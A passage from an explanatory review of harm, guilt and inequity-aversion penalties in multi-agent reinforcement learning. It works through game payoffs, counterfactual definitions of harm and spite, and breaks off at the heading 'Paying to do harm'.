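# Guilt and harm penalties in multi-agent reinforcement learning: effects on harmful play and on winning

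## Rewards, games and the penalty term

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A harm penalty is a term in an agent's reward that lowers the reward when the agent's behaviour leaves other agents worse off. Researchers use it to discourage agents from attacking, exploiting or obstructing one another, and some call it guilt. Its effect on an agent's behaviour and chances of winning also depends on what the other agents do and on the rules of the game, because both affect the agent's reward.

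### Agents, policies and rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The state then changes and the agent picks again. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. Several experiments with harm penalties train their agents with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an algorithm that makes actions that led to higher returns more likely. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) explains that PPO prevents abrupt changes in the policy during training.

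With more than one agent the standard model is the Markov game. In the version that *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) sets out, all the agents act at each step, their joint action determines the odds of each next state, and every agent receives a reward of its own. Agent i tries to maximise

R_i(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_i(a_t, s_t) ],

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the list of everybody's actions and π is the list of everybody's policies. Agent i controls one entry in that list. It therefore has no best policy in general, only a best response to whatever the others are doing.

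The simplest way to train agents in such a setting is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This is sound while the other agents' policies are fixed. If they are learning too, each agent's environment changes as they learn, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer apply. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that people use the method anyway because it scales well and often gives good results.

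In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent matches it in strength at every stage. The scores are hard to interpret, however, because each return depends on both policies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this dependence with a small two-state game in which one agent earns a return of 6.71 against a particular fixed opponent. No policy could guarantee more than 4.74 against an opponent who plays as well as possible, and the surplus came from the fixed opponent's mistakes. To learn how good a policy is, an experimenter has to test it against an opponent trained to beat it.

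### Zero-sum, common-interest and mixed-motive games

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) sorts multi-agent settings by how the agents' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, the rewards add up to zero, so whatever one agent gains the others lose. In a common-interest game, all the agents share one reward. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes. Each agent has its own reward, and the agents can gain by cooperating but also have conflicting interests. The distinction matters for harm penalties because, in a two-player zero-sum game, penalizing an agent for everything its opponent loses also penalizes it for winning.

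*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) reports that the vast majority of games in a well-known taxonomy are common-interest or mixed-motive, but that reinforcement learning research had concentrated on conflict, especially two-player zero-sum games. In the paper's rough count of citations by keyword, around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

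Two small games show what mixed motives look like. The prisoner's dilemma has the following payoffs in the version that Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, use (the row player's payoff comes first in each cell):

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

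If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, so two self-interested players get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Some authors give the lone defector 5 instead of 4, which doesn't change this reasoning.

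The stag hunt has a different problem at its heart. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. These are the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán gives:

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, a player whose partner hunts stag does best to hunt stag too, because that earns 4 and hunting hare earns 3. But a player who doubts the partner will take the safe 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and independent learners easily settle on hare, the worse one. Early in training the partner acts more or less at random, and against a partner who picks stag half the time, stag earns 2.5 on average and hare earns 3.

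### Writing the penalty

Harm penalties come in many versions, most of which fit one general form:

training reward = environment reward − w × harm

The environment reward is the reward the game gives the agent. Harm is some measure of how much the agent's behaviour hurts the other players. The training reward is the environment reward minus harm multiplied by the penalty weight w, so at w = 0 the agent is an ordinary selfish learner. Because the learning algorithm optimises only the training reward, the agent learns to give up environment reward whenever doing so avoids a larger penalty.

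Researchers measure harm in several ways, and the choice matters, but a simple measure can show how the formula works. Here, harm is the number of points the other player loses because this player chose the less friendly action. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting lowers the other player's score by 3 points whatever that player does, from 3 to 0 for a cooperator and from 4 to 1 for a defector. For an agent with the penalty, defecting is worth 4 − 3w against a cooperator and 1 − 3w against a defector, while cooperating is worth 3 and 0. Whatever the other player does, the agent should therefore defect if w is below 1/3 and cooperate if w is above 1/3.

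The same penalty weight can then raise or lower an agent's earnings, depending on its opponent. If both players have a weight above 1/3, both cooperate and each earns 3 in environment reward, compared with 1 each for two selfish players. If only one player does, it cooperates and earns 0, while the other defects and earns 4.

In the stag hunt, hunting hare lowers the payoff of a partner who hunts stag by 3 points and doesn't affect a partner who hunts hare. Mutual hare-hunting therefore counts as harmless and remains an equilibrium at any penalty weight w. The penalty can still change which equilibrium the agents learn. Early in training, when a partner chooses each action about half the time, hunting hare is worth 3 − 1.5w on average after the penalty, which is less than the 2.5 for stag once w exceeds 1/3. A penalised learner may therefore learn to hunt stag, and earn a higher environment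 reward, where an unpenalised one would have learned to hunt hare.

### Which reward to read

All of these results are in environment reward, because training reward subtracts the penalty and so falls for any fixed behaviour that does harm, however well the agent plays. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a weight of w = 0.2 is too small to change what the agents do. Both still defect and earn 1 each from the game, but each one's training reward is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A plot of training reward would show a 60% drop even though their play hasn't changed.

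The error can also run the other way, when an agent looks successful by its own reward but does badly in the game. Tennant and colleagues ran populations of sixteen agents for 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent chose a partner for a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Different types of agent had different moral rewards. The type they call deontological received −5 for defecting against a partner who had cooperated on its previous move, and 0 otherwise. Across the populations, this type earned the lowest game reward of all nine types, yet it obtained high levels of its own moral reward in many of them, especially where its own kind formed the majority. The penalty applied only to defection against a cooperator, so choosing a known defector carried no risk of a penalty. The deontological agents learned to seek out aggressive partners, who then exploited them.

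That experiment can show only a limited amount about harm penalties in general, because the moral reward replaced the game reward instead of being subtracted from it. When a partner took advantage of a deontological agent, the reward that agent was learning to maximise did not fall. An agent that receives the game reward minus a penalty has at least some reason to avoid such partners. The experiment still clearly shows that it matters which reward is plotted.

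### Why a harm penalty is not ordinary reward shaping

Practitioners add terms to rewards all the time, mostly to speed up learning. A football-playing agent that receives a reward only for goals may wait a long time for its first lesson, so its designer adds small rewards for moving the ball forward. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the small rewards and forgets about goals. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ that scores each state, and the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

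F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole episode, these terms cancel in pairs. If Φ is set to zero at the end, their discounted total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions can't change this total, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for single agents in 1999. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the result to Markov games, where potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria. They also proved a converse, that any added term that is not potential-based may change the equilibria of some game. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that potential-based shaping can still raise or lower the performance of multi-agent learners without changing the equilibria, presumably because it affects which equilibria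 they reach and how fast.

A harm penalty has the opposite purpose. Its designer objects to the policy that is best under the environment reward and wants the agent to prefer another one. Potential-based shaping would be useless for this. Suppose a designer set Φ to minus the damage the agent had done so far. The agent would lose reward when it caused damage and then regain exactly that amount over the rest of the episode. To deter damage, a penalty has to lower the agent's total return.

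Garrido-Merchán notes that if each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives the sum of both players' rewards, the game becomes a common-interest game whose only equilibrium is mutual cooperation. He accepts that summing the rewards may be the right engineering decision, but argues that whoever does it should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it. Adding a harm penalty may likewise be the right decision, but it should also be reported as a change to the problem.

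A harm penalty need not change behaviour. The converse that Lu and colleagues proved concerns guarantees across all games, and a particular penalty may have no effect in a particular game. *ARMS* (2026) gives a test for deterministic environments. The test holds the other agents' policies fixed and ranks everything an agent could do, once by the old reward and once by the new. If the two rankings agree for every agent, the equilibria are the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty with w = 0.2 leaves the rankings unchanged, because defecting still beats cooperating by 3.4 to 3 against a cooperator and by 0.4 to 0 against a defector. With w = 0.5, cooperating beats defecting. In a large game, nobody can work out by hand the weight at which the rankings change, so an experimenter who tries a single weight and sees no effect has learned little about penalties in general.

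### Less harm, and just as many wins?

Researchers who add a harm penalty want to know whether it reduces harmful play and whether the agent still wins. They can measure harm directly if they use the same measure for agents with and without the penalty. Winning is harder to define because it can mean a high environment reward or a high win rate, which is the share of contests that an agent wins against a stated set of opponents. The two can differ even in the prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators earn 3 each and neither beats the other, while a lone defector beats a cooperator 4 to 0.

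The hoped-for result is that harm falls and wins do not, but an experiment can produce it even when the penalty has done nothing. Harmful play may never have increased reward in that environment. For example, two agents that have learned to cooperate in a stag hunt do no harm and score 4 each whether the penalty weight w is 0 or 1. Novice agents often do damage through lack of skill and do less as they improve, so a comparison of early with late training will show harm falling and scores rising whatever the weight. Weak opponents can also hide a real reduction in wins, since an agent that would win comfortably without harming anyone loses nothing by avoiding harm.

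In self-play, when two copies of an agent meet in a symmetric contest without draws, each wins half the time on average. This holds whether the agent is ruthless or so heavily penalised that it barely competes, so a 50% win rate between copies is no evidence that the penalty left the agent's ability to win intact.

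## How harm is defined and turned into a penalty

A small example helps to compare the measures of harm. An agent has 10 points and its rival has 6. The agent can take 4 points from the rival, but one of them is lost, so the agent gains only 3 and the scores become 13 and 2. An agent without a penalty takes the points, while an agent with one takes them only if doing so raises its penalty by less than 3.

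### Counting the rival's points

In the simplest form, the training reward includes the rival's reward multiplied by a weight:

training reward = r_i + w × r_j

Here r_i is the agent's environment reward and r_j is the rival's. Taking the points gains the agent 3 and loses the rival 4, so it changes the sum r_i + w r_j by 3 − 4w. At w = 0.5 the change is +1, and the agent takes the points. It leaves them alone only if w is above 3/4. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) gives one type of agent a weight of 1 and calls it utilitarian, because it maximises the two players' combined reward. A utilitarian agent would leave the rival alone here, since the theft would reduce the combined reward from 16 to 15. If the theft lost no points, the total would stay at 16 and the agent would be indifferent.

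A linear weight also pays the agent for helping. At w = 0.5, the agent would give up 1 point to hand the rival 3. A designer who only wants to discourage harm can instead penalise the rival's shortfall below a reference point b_j:

training reward = r_i − w × max(0, b_j − r_j)

If the reference point is the 6 points the rival already has, the theft creates a shortfall of 4, and at w = 0.5 the agent's net gain is again 3 − 2 = 1. The two forms give different results when a move can either help or hurt the rival. Suppose the rival loses 4 points half the time and gains 4 points the other half. With the linear weight, the losses and gains cancel out, so the average penalty is 0. The shortfall form ignores the gains, so the average harm is 2 and the average penalty is 1.

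### Guilt as letting someone down

In psychological game theory, players' payoffs can depend on what they believe as well as on what they do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, use it to model guilt as the cost of disappointing somebody. Player j starts the game expecting a payoff E_j and ends it with m_j. The amount by which j is let down is

D_j = max(0, E_j − m_j).

Some of that disappointment may have nothing to do with player i. So they hold everybody else's moves fixed, find the smallest let-down that i could have brought about by playing differently, and subtract it. The remainder, G_ij, is the part due to i, who maximises

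u_i = m_i − Σ_j θ_ij G_ij.

The guilt sensitivity θ_ij plays the same role as the penalty weight w. If the rival expected to keep its 6 points, the theft leaves it 4 short, and at θ = 0.5 the agent again gains 1. If the rival had expected 9, it would be 3 short without the theft and 7 short with it, and only the difference of 4 is attributed to the agent. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that leaving out this subtraction wouldn't change what players choose. But it would lower the training reward of an agent that had done nothing wrong.

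The agent's gain depends heavily on what the rival expected. If the rival was sure that the agent would rob it, it expected only 2 points and isn't let down, so the agent keeps the full gain of 3. If the rival put the probability of a robbery at p, it expected 6 − 4p points. The robbery then lets it down by 4 − 4p, and at θ = 0.5 the agent gains 1 + 2p.

A learning agent has to estimate these expectations. In Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, each agent keeps track of how likely the other is to cooperate, and also of how likely the other thinks the agent itself is to cooperate. From these two beliefs and the game's payoffs it calculates φ_j, the payoff that it thinks the other expects. Its training reward is

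r_i − θ_ij × max(0, φ_j − r_j).

Nguyen and colleagues work out what this does in a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 40 each and two hare hunters get 20 each. If one player hunts each animal, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter can therefore raise another hare hunter's payoff from 20 to 30 by switching to stag, at a cost of 20 to itself. The guilt term rules out mutual hare hunting as an equilibrium if φ_j is above 20 and

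θ_ij > 20 / (min(φ_j, 30) − 20).

If the other player expects 25, any sensitivity above 4 is enough. If it expects 20 or less, no sensitivity is high enough, because a player who expects the poor outcome isn't disappointed by it. In our example, an agent that regularly robs its rivals could similarly teach them to expect it, so its penalty would shrink with every robbery. With a fixed reference point, the penalty would stay the same.

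A person who tries not to let others down can leave them worse off. In one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Ann chooses between giving Bob $5 for certain and taking a gamble that pays him $0 or $12 with equal odds. Bob expects her to gamble, so he expects $6 on average. The gamble leaves him $6 short half the time, an average let-down of $3, while the safe choice always leaves him $1 short. A guilt-averse Ann therefore picks the safe $5, although this gives Bob $1 less on average. If she instead put a linear weight on Bob's payoff, she would gamble.

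Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe a second kind of guilt, guilt from blame, which depends on how much the victim blames the player. Suppose Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2 and sees only what she has left. A lone thief gets the $2. If Ann and Bob each have a guilt sensitivity θ between 1 and 2, neither steals under the first kind of guilt, because the thief's guilt, 2θ, would outweigh the gain of 2. But if Cleo cannot tell who robbed her, at least one of them would bear no more than half the blame. That player's guilt would be at most θ, which is less than 2, so that player would steal. A penalty based on what victims can observe is therefore weaker against harm they cannot trace. In a simulation, the experimenter knows who did what and can penalize the right agent.

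### A fixed cost for a forbidden act

A designer can penalize certain acts without measuring the victim's loss. For example, the deontological rule of Tennant and colleagues applies a penalty of 5, about the highest payoff in any of their games. If a designer subtracted that penalty from the game reward, robbing a rival who had just cooperated would yield 3 − 5 = −2, so the agent would not take the points.

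However, a fixed penalty doesn't grow with the damage. If the agent could gain 9 by robbing a richer rival, the penalty would still be 5, so the robbery would be worth +4. Such an agent gives up small thefts but still commits large ones, and once it has decided to steal, the penalty gives it no reason to take less.

Tennant and colleagues also tried a kindness reward, which gives an agent 5 whenever it cooperates. In a game of fixed length, this is equivalent to a penalty of 5 for every defection, since the two rewards differ by the same constant on each move. Unlike the deontological rule, the kindness reward makes no exception for defecting against a partner who defected first.

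### Inequity aversion

Economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike unequal payoffs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, brought it to multi-agent reinforcement learning. In a game with N players, player i's utility is

U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) × Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0).

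The coefficient α penalises an agent for being behind others, and β penalises it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely liken these penalties to envy and guilt.

In the example, the theft would widen the agent's lead from 4 to 11. With β = 0.5, the penalty would grow by 3.5, which is more than the gain of 3, so the agent would end up 0.5 worse off and doesn't steal. But only 2 of those 3.5 points come from the rival's loss. The other 1.5 come from the agent's own gain, and would apply even if it had found the 3 points without taking them from anyone. In this model, guilt is a penalty for leading, whether or not the lead came from harming anyone.

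Now suppose the agent has 6 points and the rival has 14. The same theft brings the scores to 9 and 10. The agent is behind both before and after, so the guilt part of the penalty stays at zero. The gap shrinks by 7, which lowers the envy part by 3.5 if α is also 0.5. The theft is now worth 6.5 to the agent, more than twice the 3 it would be worth without a penalty. The table gives the change in training reward from the theft in both situations.

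| Penalty (weight 0.5, except for the fixed cost) | Agent 10, rival 6 | Agent 6, rival 14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | +3 |
| Linear weight on the rival's reward | +1 | +1 |
| Shortfall below what the rival had | +1 | +1 |
| Guilt aversion, rival expected no theft | +1 | +1 |
| Guilt aversion, rival expected the theft | +3 | +3 |
| Fixed cost of 5 | −2 | −2 |
| Inequity aversion, guilt coefficient only | −0.5 | +3 |
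| Inequity aversion, guilt and envy coefficients | −0.5 | +6.5 |

Only inequity aversion gives different results in the two columns, because it alone depends on who is ahead. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, the theft would be worth +2.65 to the agent in the lead and +38 to the agent behind. The equality reward that Tennant and colleagues tested also favors theft by the agent behind. This reward is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between the two payoffs to their sum. The theft lowers it from 0.75 to 0.27 when the agent leads and raises it from 0.60 to 0.95 when the agent trails.

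The result also depends on how many others are playing. Suppose three bystanders with 6 points each join the game, and the agent again has 10. The theft widens the agent's lead by 7 over the victim and by 3 over each bystander, for a total of 16. Dividing by N − 1 = 4 and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, so the agent now has a net gain of 1 from the theft it refused in the two-player game.

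In a game that unfolds over time, players rarely earn their rewards at the same moment, and an agent might seem to be ahead merely because it was paid first. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t−1) + r_j(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast the past fades. Suppose that γλ is 0.9 and the agent earns a point one step before the rival does. It is 1 ahead at first and then 0.1 behind, whereas a comparison of the raw rewards would put it 1 ahead and then 1 behind. The fading also means that the agent pays only for recent advantages, so an old lead eventually costs nothing.

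### Different weights for different victims

Each of the measures of harm can carry a separate weight for each victim, as θ_ij does in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model. If h_ij is the harm that agent i does to player j, then

training reward = r_i − Σ_j w_ij × h_ij.

Suppose a designer gives teammates a moral weight of 1 and opponents a weight of 0.5, and measures harm by the shortfall. The theft is then worth −1 if the victim is a teammate and +1 if the victim is an opponent. An agent that can choose its victims will prefer those with low weights. Harm to one group may therefore fall while harm to another rises, so an experimenter has to measure both.

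### Counterfactual harm

All the shortfall forms need a baseline, a payoff with which to compare what the victim actually got. The obvious one is the payoff that the victim would have had if the agent had acted differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what they describe as the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. They turn this into a formula by comparing the action a with a default action ā:

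h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here x stands for the circumstances, y for the actual outcome and U for the affected person's utility. To calculate the harm, one first uses what happened to infer the hidden facts of the case, such as how severe a patient's illness was. One then works out which outcomes y* the default action could have led to, given the same hidden facts, and how likely each was. Finally, one averages the amount by which the person would have been better off, counting cases where she would have been worse off as zero. The harm-penalised utility is

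V = U − λh,

where λ is the penalty weight.

A medical example shows why the hidden facts matter. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the 20% killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. This difference is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so a linear weight on the patient's outcome gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

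They prove a broader result about objectives that score only actions and outcomes, with no counterfactual comparison. Under mild conditions, every such objective has a best policy that does needless harm after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. The linear weight is an objective of this kind. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, and it uses the authors' own definition of harm.

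Counterfactual harm can sometimes be reduced with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their formula to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives a similar example with four patients and two rounds of treatment. Operating on everyone in both rounds yields a total outcome of 30 and a harm rate of one half, while operating only in the first round yields 29 and one quarter. In both examples, the harm and benefit fall on patients whom the decision-maker is trying to help. In a game, the first term of V would be the agent's own environment reward, while h would measure the rival's loss, so there is no guarantee that the agent could avoid harm while giving up so little reward.

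### Which default?

The formula can't be applied until someone chooses a default action. Doing nothing is a natural choice, but it isn't always suitable. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet few people would say Batman harmed him. Here, Richens and colleagues would make not giving the default, so the harm is zero. If Robin had already paid for the clubs and Batman were the shop assistant, they would make handing over the clubs the default, so keeping them would be harmful.

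Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use the same golf-club story but replace the default action with a default utility. By their definition, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than the default utility, and causes it instead of some better outcome. The default can reflect what the person is entitled to expect. A waiter in the United States can normally count on a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him, but in much of Europe the same customer does no harm. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) makes the amount of harm depend on the gap between the default utility and the utility of the outcome. In our example, a rival entitled to its 6 points suffers a harm of 4. If it had stolen 4 of those points from the agent, it would be entitled to only 2, and taking the stolen points back would do no harm.

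In a contest, what players expect can differ from what they are entitled to. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) argue that their theory of guilt allows for people lying without suffering for it, and they discuss bluffing at poker. Poker players allow for bluffs, so a bluff need not let anyone down. But if players have come to expect cheating, it does not count as harm under an expectation baseline either. It would still count as harm under an entitlement baseline, but the designer would have to decide in advance what every player is entitled to.

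### Objections to the counterfactual definition

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can hide real harm. If a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction, the calculated harm is zero when following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone who asks whether the treatment harmed the patient wants a comparison with no treatment. They also criticise the definition that Beckers and colleagues propose, using the case of an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but a second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried. Under that definition the officer is responsible, because one can imagine a rescue attempt while assuming that the second sharpshooter still doesn't fire. Under the counterfactual formula the officer did no harm,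 since the soldier would have died either way.

Counterfactual harm can miss a real harm when several agents might have caused it. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so Alice's counterfactual harm is zero. In a game where many agents steal, an agent could take everything a rival had and incur no penalty, because somebody else would have taken it. Richens and colleagues fix this with path-specific harm, which ignores effects that run through other agents' choices. Eve did not actually steal anything, so they hold her behavior fixed. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone, so her theft counts as harm.

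But they don't always want to ignore other agents. If Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing $2, they say that Alice harmed him. If Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, they say that she did not harm him in the sense that matters. The two stories have the same causal structure, so no single formula can produce both results, and they use path-specific harm for the first and total harm for the second. A human judge can choose between the two measures case by case, but a reward function needs a rule for choosing before training starts.

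Another objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Li and colleagues face this problem when they estimate a harm rate, the probability that an action leaves an individual worse off than a reference action. They subtract β times this rate from the outcome. Under the model they use as their main example, the rate is

Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) ),

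where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the action, and r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action. The correlation ρ between an individual's two outcomes is the difficulty, because the data cannot reveal it. If the action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% at ρ = 0 but only about 1% at ρ = 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. In a simulated game the problem is smaller, since an experimenter can save the state, rerun it with the default action and the same random numbers, and compare the results. The other agents must be free to respond in the rerun, unless the experimenter wants a path-specific measure.

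Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that counterfactual comparisons can also go round in circles. In their invented example, outcomes for tuberculosis patients range from 1 (death) to 6 (a complete cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

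Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which is 3.5 for all three options. But this doesn't distinguish a treatment that kills some patients from one that only fails to save them.

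The circle arises because the comparison counts how many patients do worse, and because the baseline moves to the new treatment after each switch. A harm penalty with one fixed default assigns each action a single number, so ranking actions by their penalties cannot produce a circle. A designer who updates the baseline during a game, for example to whatever the rival has at each step, loses that guarantee.

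### Omissions, retaliation and collisions

If harm is measured against a default of doing nothing, an agent that stands by while a teammate loses points does no harm. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, Pereira, Han and colleagues treat guilt as something that can follow from inappropriate inaction as well as from action. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula also covers omissions whenever the other player expected help. In a contest, however, a designer has to limit which omissions count, because otherwise an agent could be penalized for not letting its opponent win.

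Pereira and colleagues also argue that unintended harm should be discounted because it is unavoidable and avenging it would start an arms race. Applying this to a trained agent would require knowing what harm it foresaw. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), one can approximately infer from data on an AI's behaviour how much harm it believes its decisions cause. Most harm penalties avoid this problem by applying to all damage, whether or not the agent foresaw it.

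An agent that is penalized for every loss it inflicts is also penalized for retaliating, which makes it easier to exploit. The deontological rule that Tennant and colleagues use exempts retaliation, but it depends only on the previous move, not on who defected first. If one agent defects by accident and the other retaliates, the first may then defect again without a penalty, and the cycle can continue. An entitlement baseline would let a victim recover only what it had lost, but it would have to track every earlier theft. Punishment on behalf of a group also needs an exemption. In the games that Hughes and colleagues use, players can fine one another, and a penalty on all harm would discourage the fines that protect a shared resource.

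Whether a driver caused harm in a collision depends on which alternatives are considered. Suppose a racing car holds its line and another car swerves into it. The first car harmed the other driver if the default is that it wasn't on the track, but not if the default is that it held its line. A fixed penalty for contact would apply to both cars. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, slightly injuring its passenger, to avoid a worse crash into a stationary vehicle. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed the passenger but did not strictly harm him, because the alternative was worse. If it could also have alerted him, and he could have steered to safety, it strictly harmed him. Attributing fault in a race requires similar decisions about what each driver could have done.

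### The loss that winning inflicts

In the medical examples, any loss to the patient is a reason for concern because the doctor isn't competing with the patient, but in a contest some loss to the other side is part of winning. Suppose that, in the original example, whoever finishes with more points also receives a prize worth 5 points. With 10 points against 6, the agent wins the prize without touching the rival's points. If it had given up the prize, the rival would have finished with 11, so the rival has lost 5, which the agent could have avoided only by not winning. If the agent also takes 4 of the rival's points, it does 4 points of further harm that it didn't need to do to win.

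A penalty on the rival's whole shortfall below 11 covers both the lost prize and the theft. With a penalty weight of w, the prize is then worth 5 − 5w to the agent, so the agent does better to give it up at any weight above 1. If the penalty covers only the theft, the prize is worth 5 at every weight. The theft is worth 3 − 4w under either penalty, so at a weight of 0.9 the agent does not steal but still wins. At a weight of 2, it throws the contest under the broad penalty but wins without stealing under the narrow one. A heavy penalty may therefore ruin an agent's win rate because it penalises winning itself.

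The two losses are harder to separate when the harm decides the result. Suppose the agent has 8 points and the rival has 9, and a theft changes the score to 11 to 5, which wins the agent the prize. Without the theft, the rival would have won the prize and finished with 14 points, so its whole loss is 9. One way to isolate the further harm is to hold the result fixed and compare the rival's 5 points with the 9 it would have had if the agent had won without stealing. The further harm is then 4 points. This measure is path-specific because it excludes the loss that the theft causes by changing who wins.

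Holding the result fixed means that the agent is never penalized for winning, but it also means a smaller penalty for winning by theft. The theft gains the agent 8 points, 3 directly and 5 from the prize. If the penalty counts the whole loss of 9, a weight above 8/9 is enough to deter the theft. If it counts only the further harm of 4, the weight has to be above 2. A designer who wants the agent to compete hard but fairly may therefore need a heavier weight on a narrower measure of harm.

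In a game such as chess, the players' payoffs depend only on the result. Holding the result fixed also fixes the payoffs, so a narrow penalty based on payoffs would always be zero. To discourage harm in such a game, a designer has to measure something other than payoffs. In a race scored only by finishing order, for example, the designer could base the penalty on damage to other cars, or set a fixed penalty for ramming and none for overtaking.

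## Spite, and why relative scoring rewards it

A selfish agent harms a rival when doing so pays and otherwise leaves it alone. A spiteful agent values the rival's loss for its own sake. In a reward function, spite is a negative weight on the other player's reward:

training reward = r_i − β × r_j.

This is the linear form from the previous section with w = −β. According to *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024), β is the "degree of spite" that Morgan and Steiglitz introduced in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (2003). At β = 0 the player is selfish, and at β = 1 it maximises its lead over the other player.

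The weight describes a reward, but people who worry about spiteful AI usually mean a motive. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. They wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, and they fear that a spiteful AI would enter destructive conflicts more readily because the other side's losses would partly make up for its own.

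Their definition includes vengefulness, which is valuing harm to those who have done wrong. It excludes punishment that serves only to deter future wrongs, since that is instrumental harm. The difference shows in what agents do when harming a rival costs them a little:

| Agent | Rival did nothing, and harm brings no gain | Rival did wrong, but nobody will learn from the punishment | Rival did wrong and may learn from the punishment |
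|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Does no harm | Does no harm | Harms if deterrence is worth the cost |
| Vengeful | Does no harm | Harms | Harms |
| Spiteful towards everyone | Harms | Harms | Harms |

### Paying to do harm

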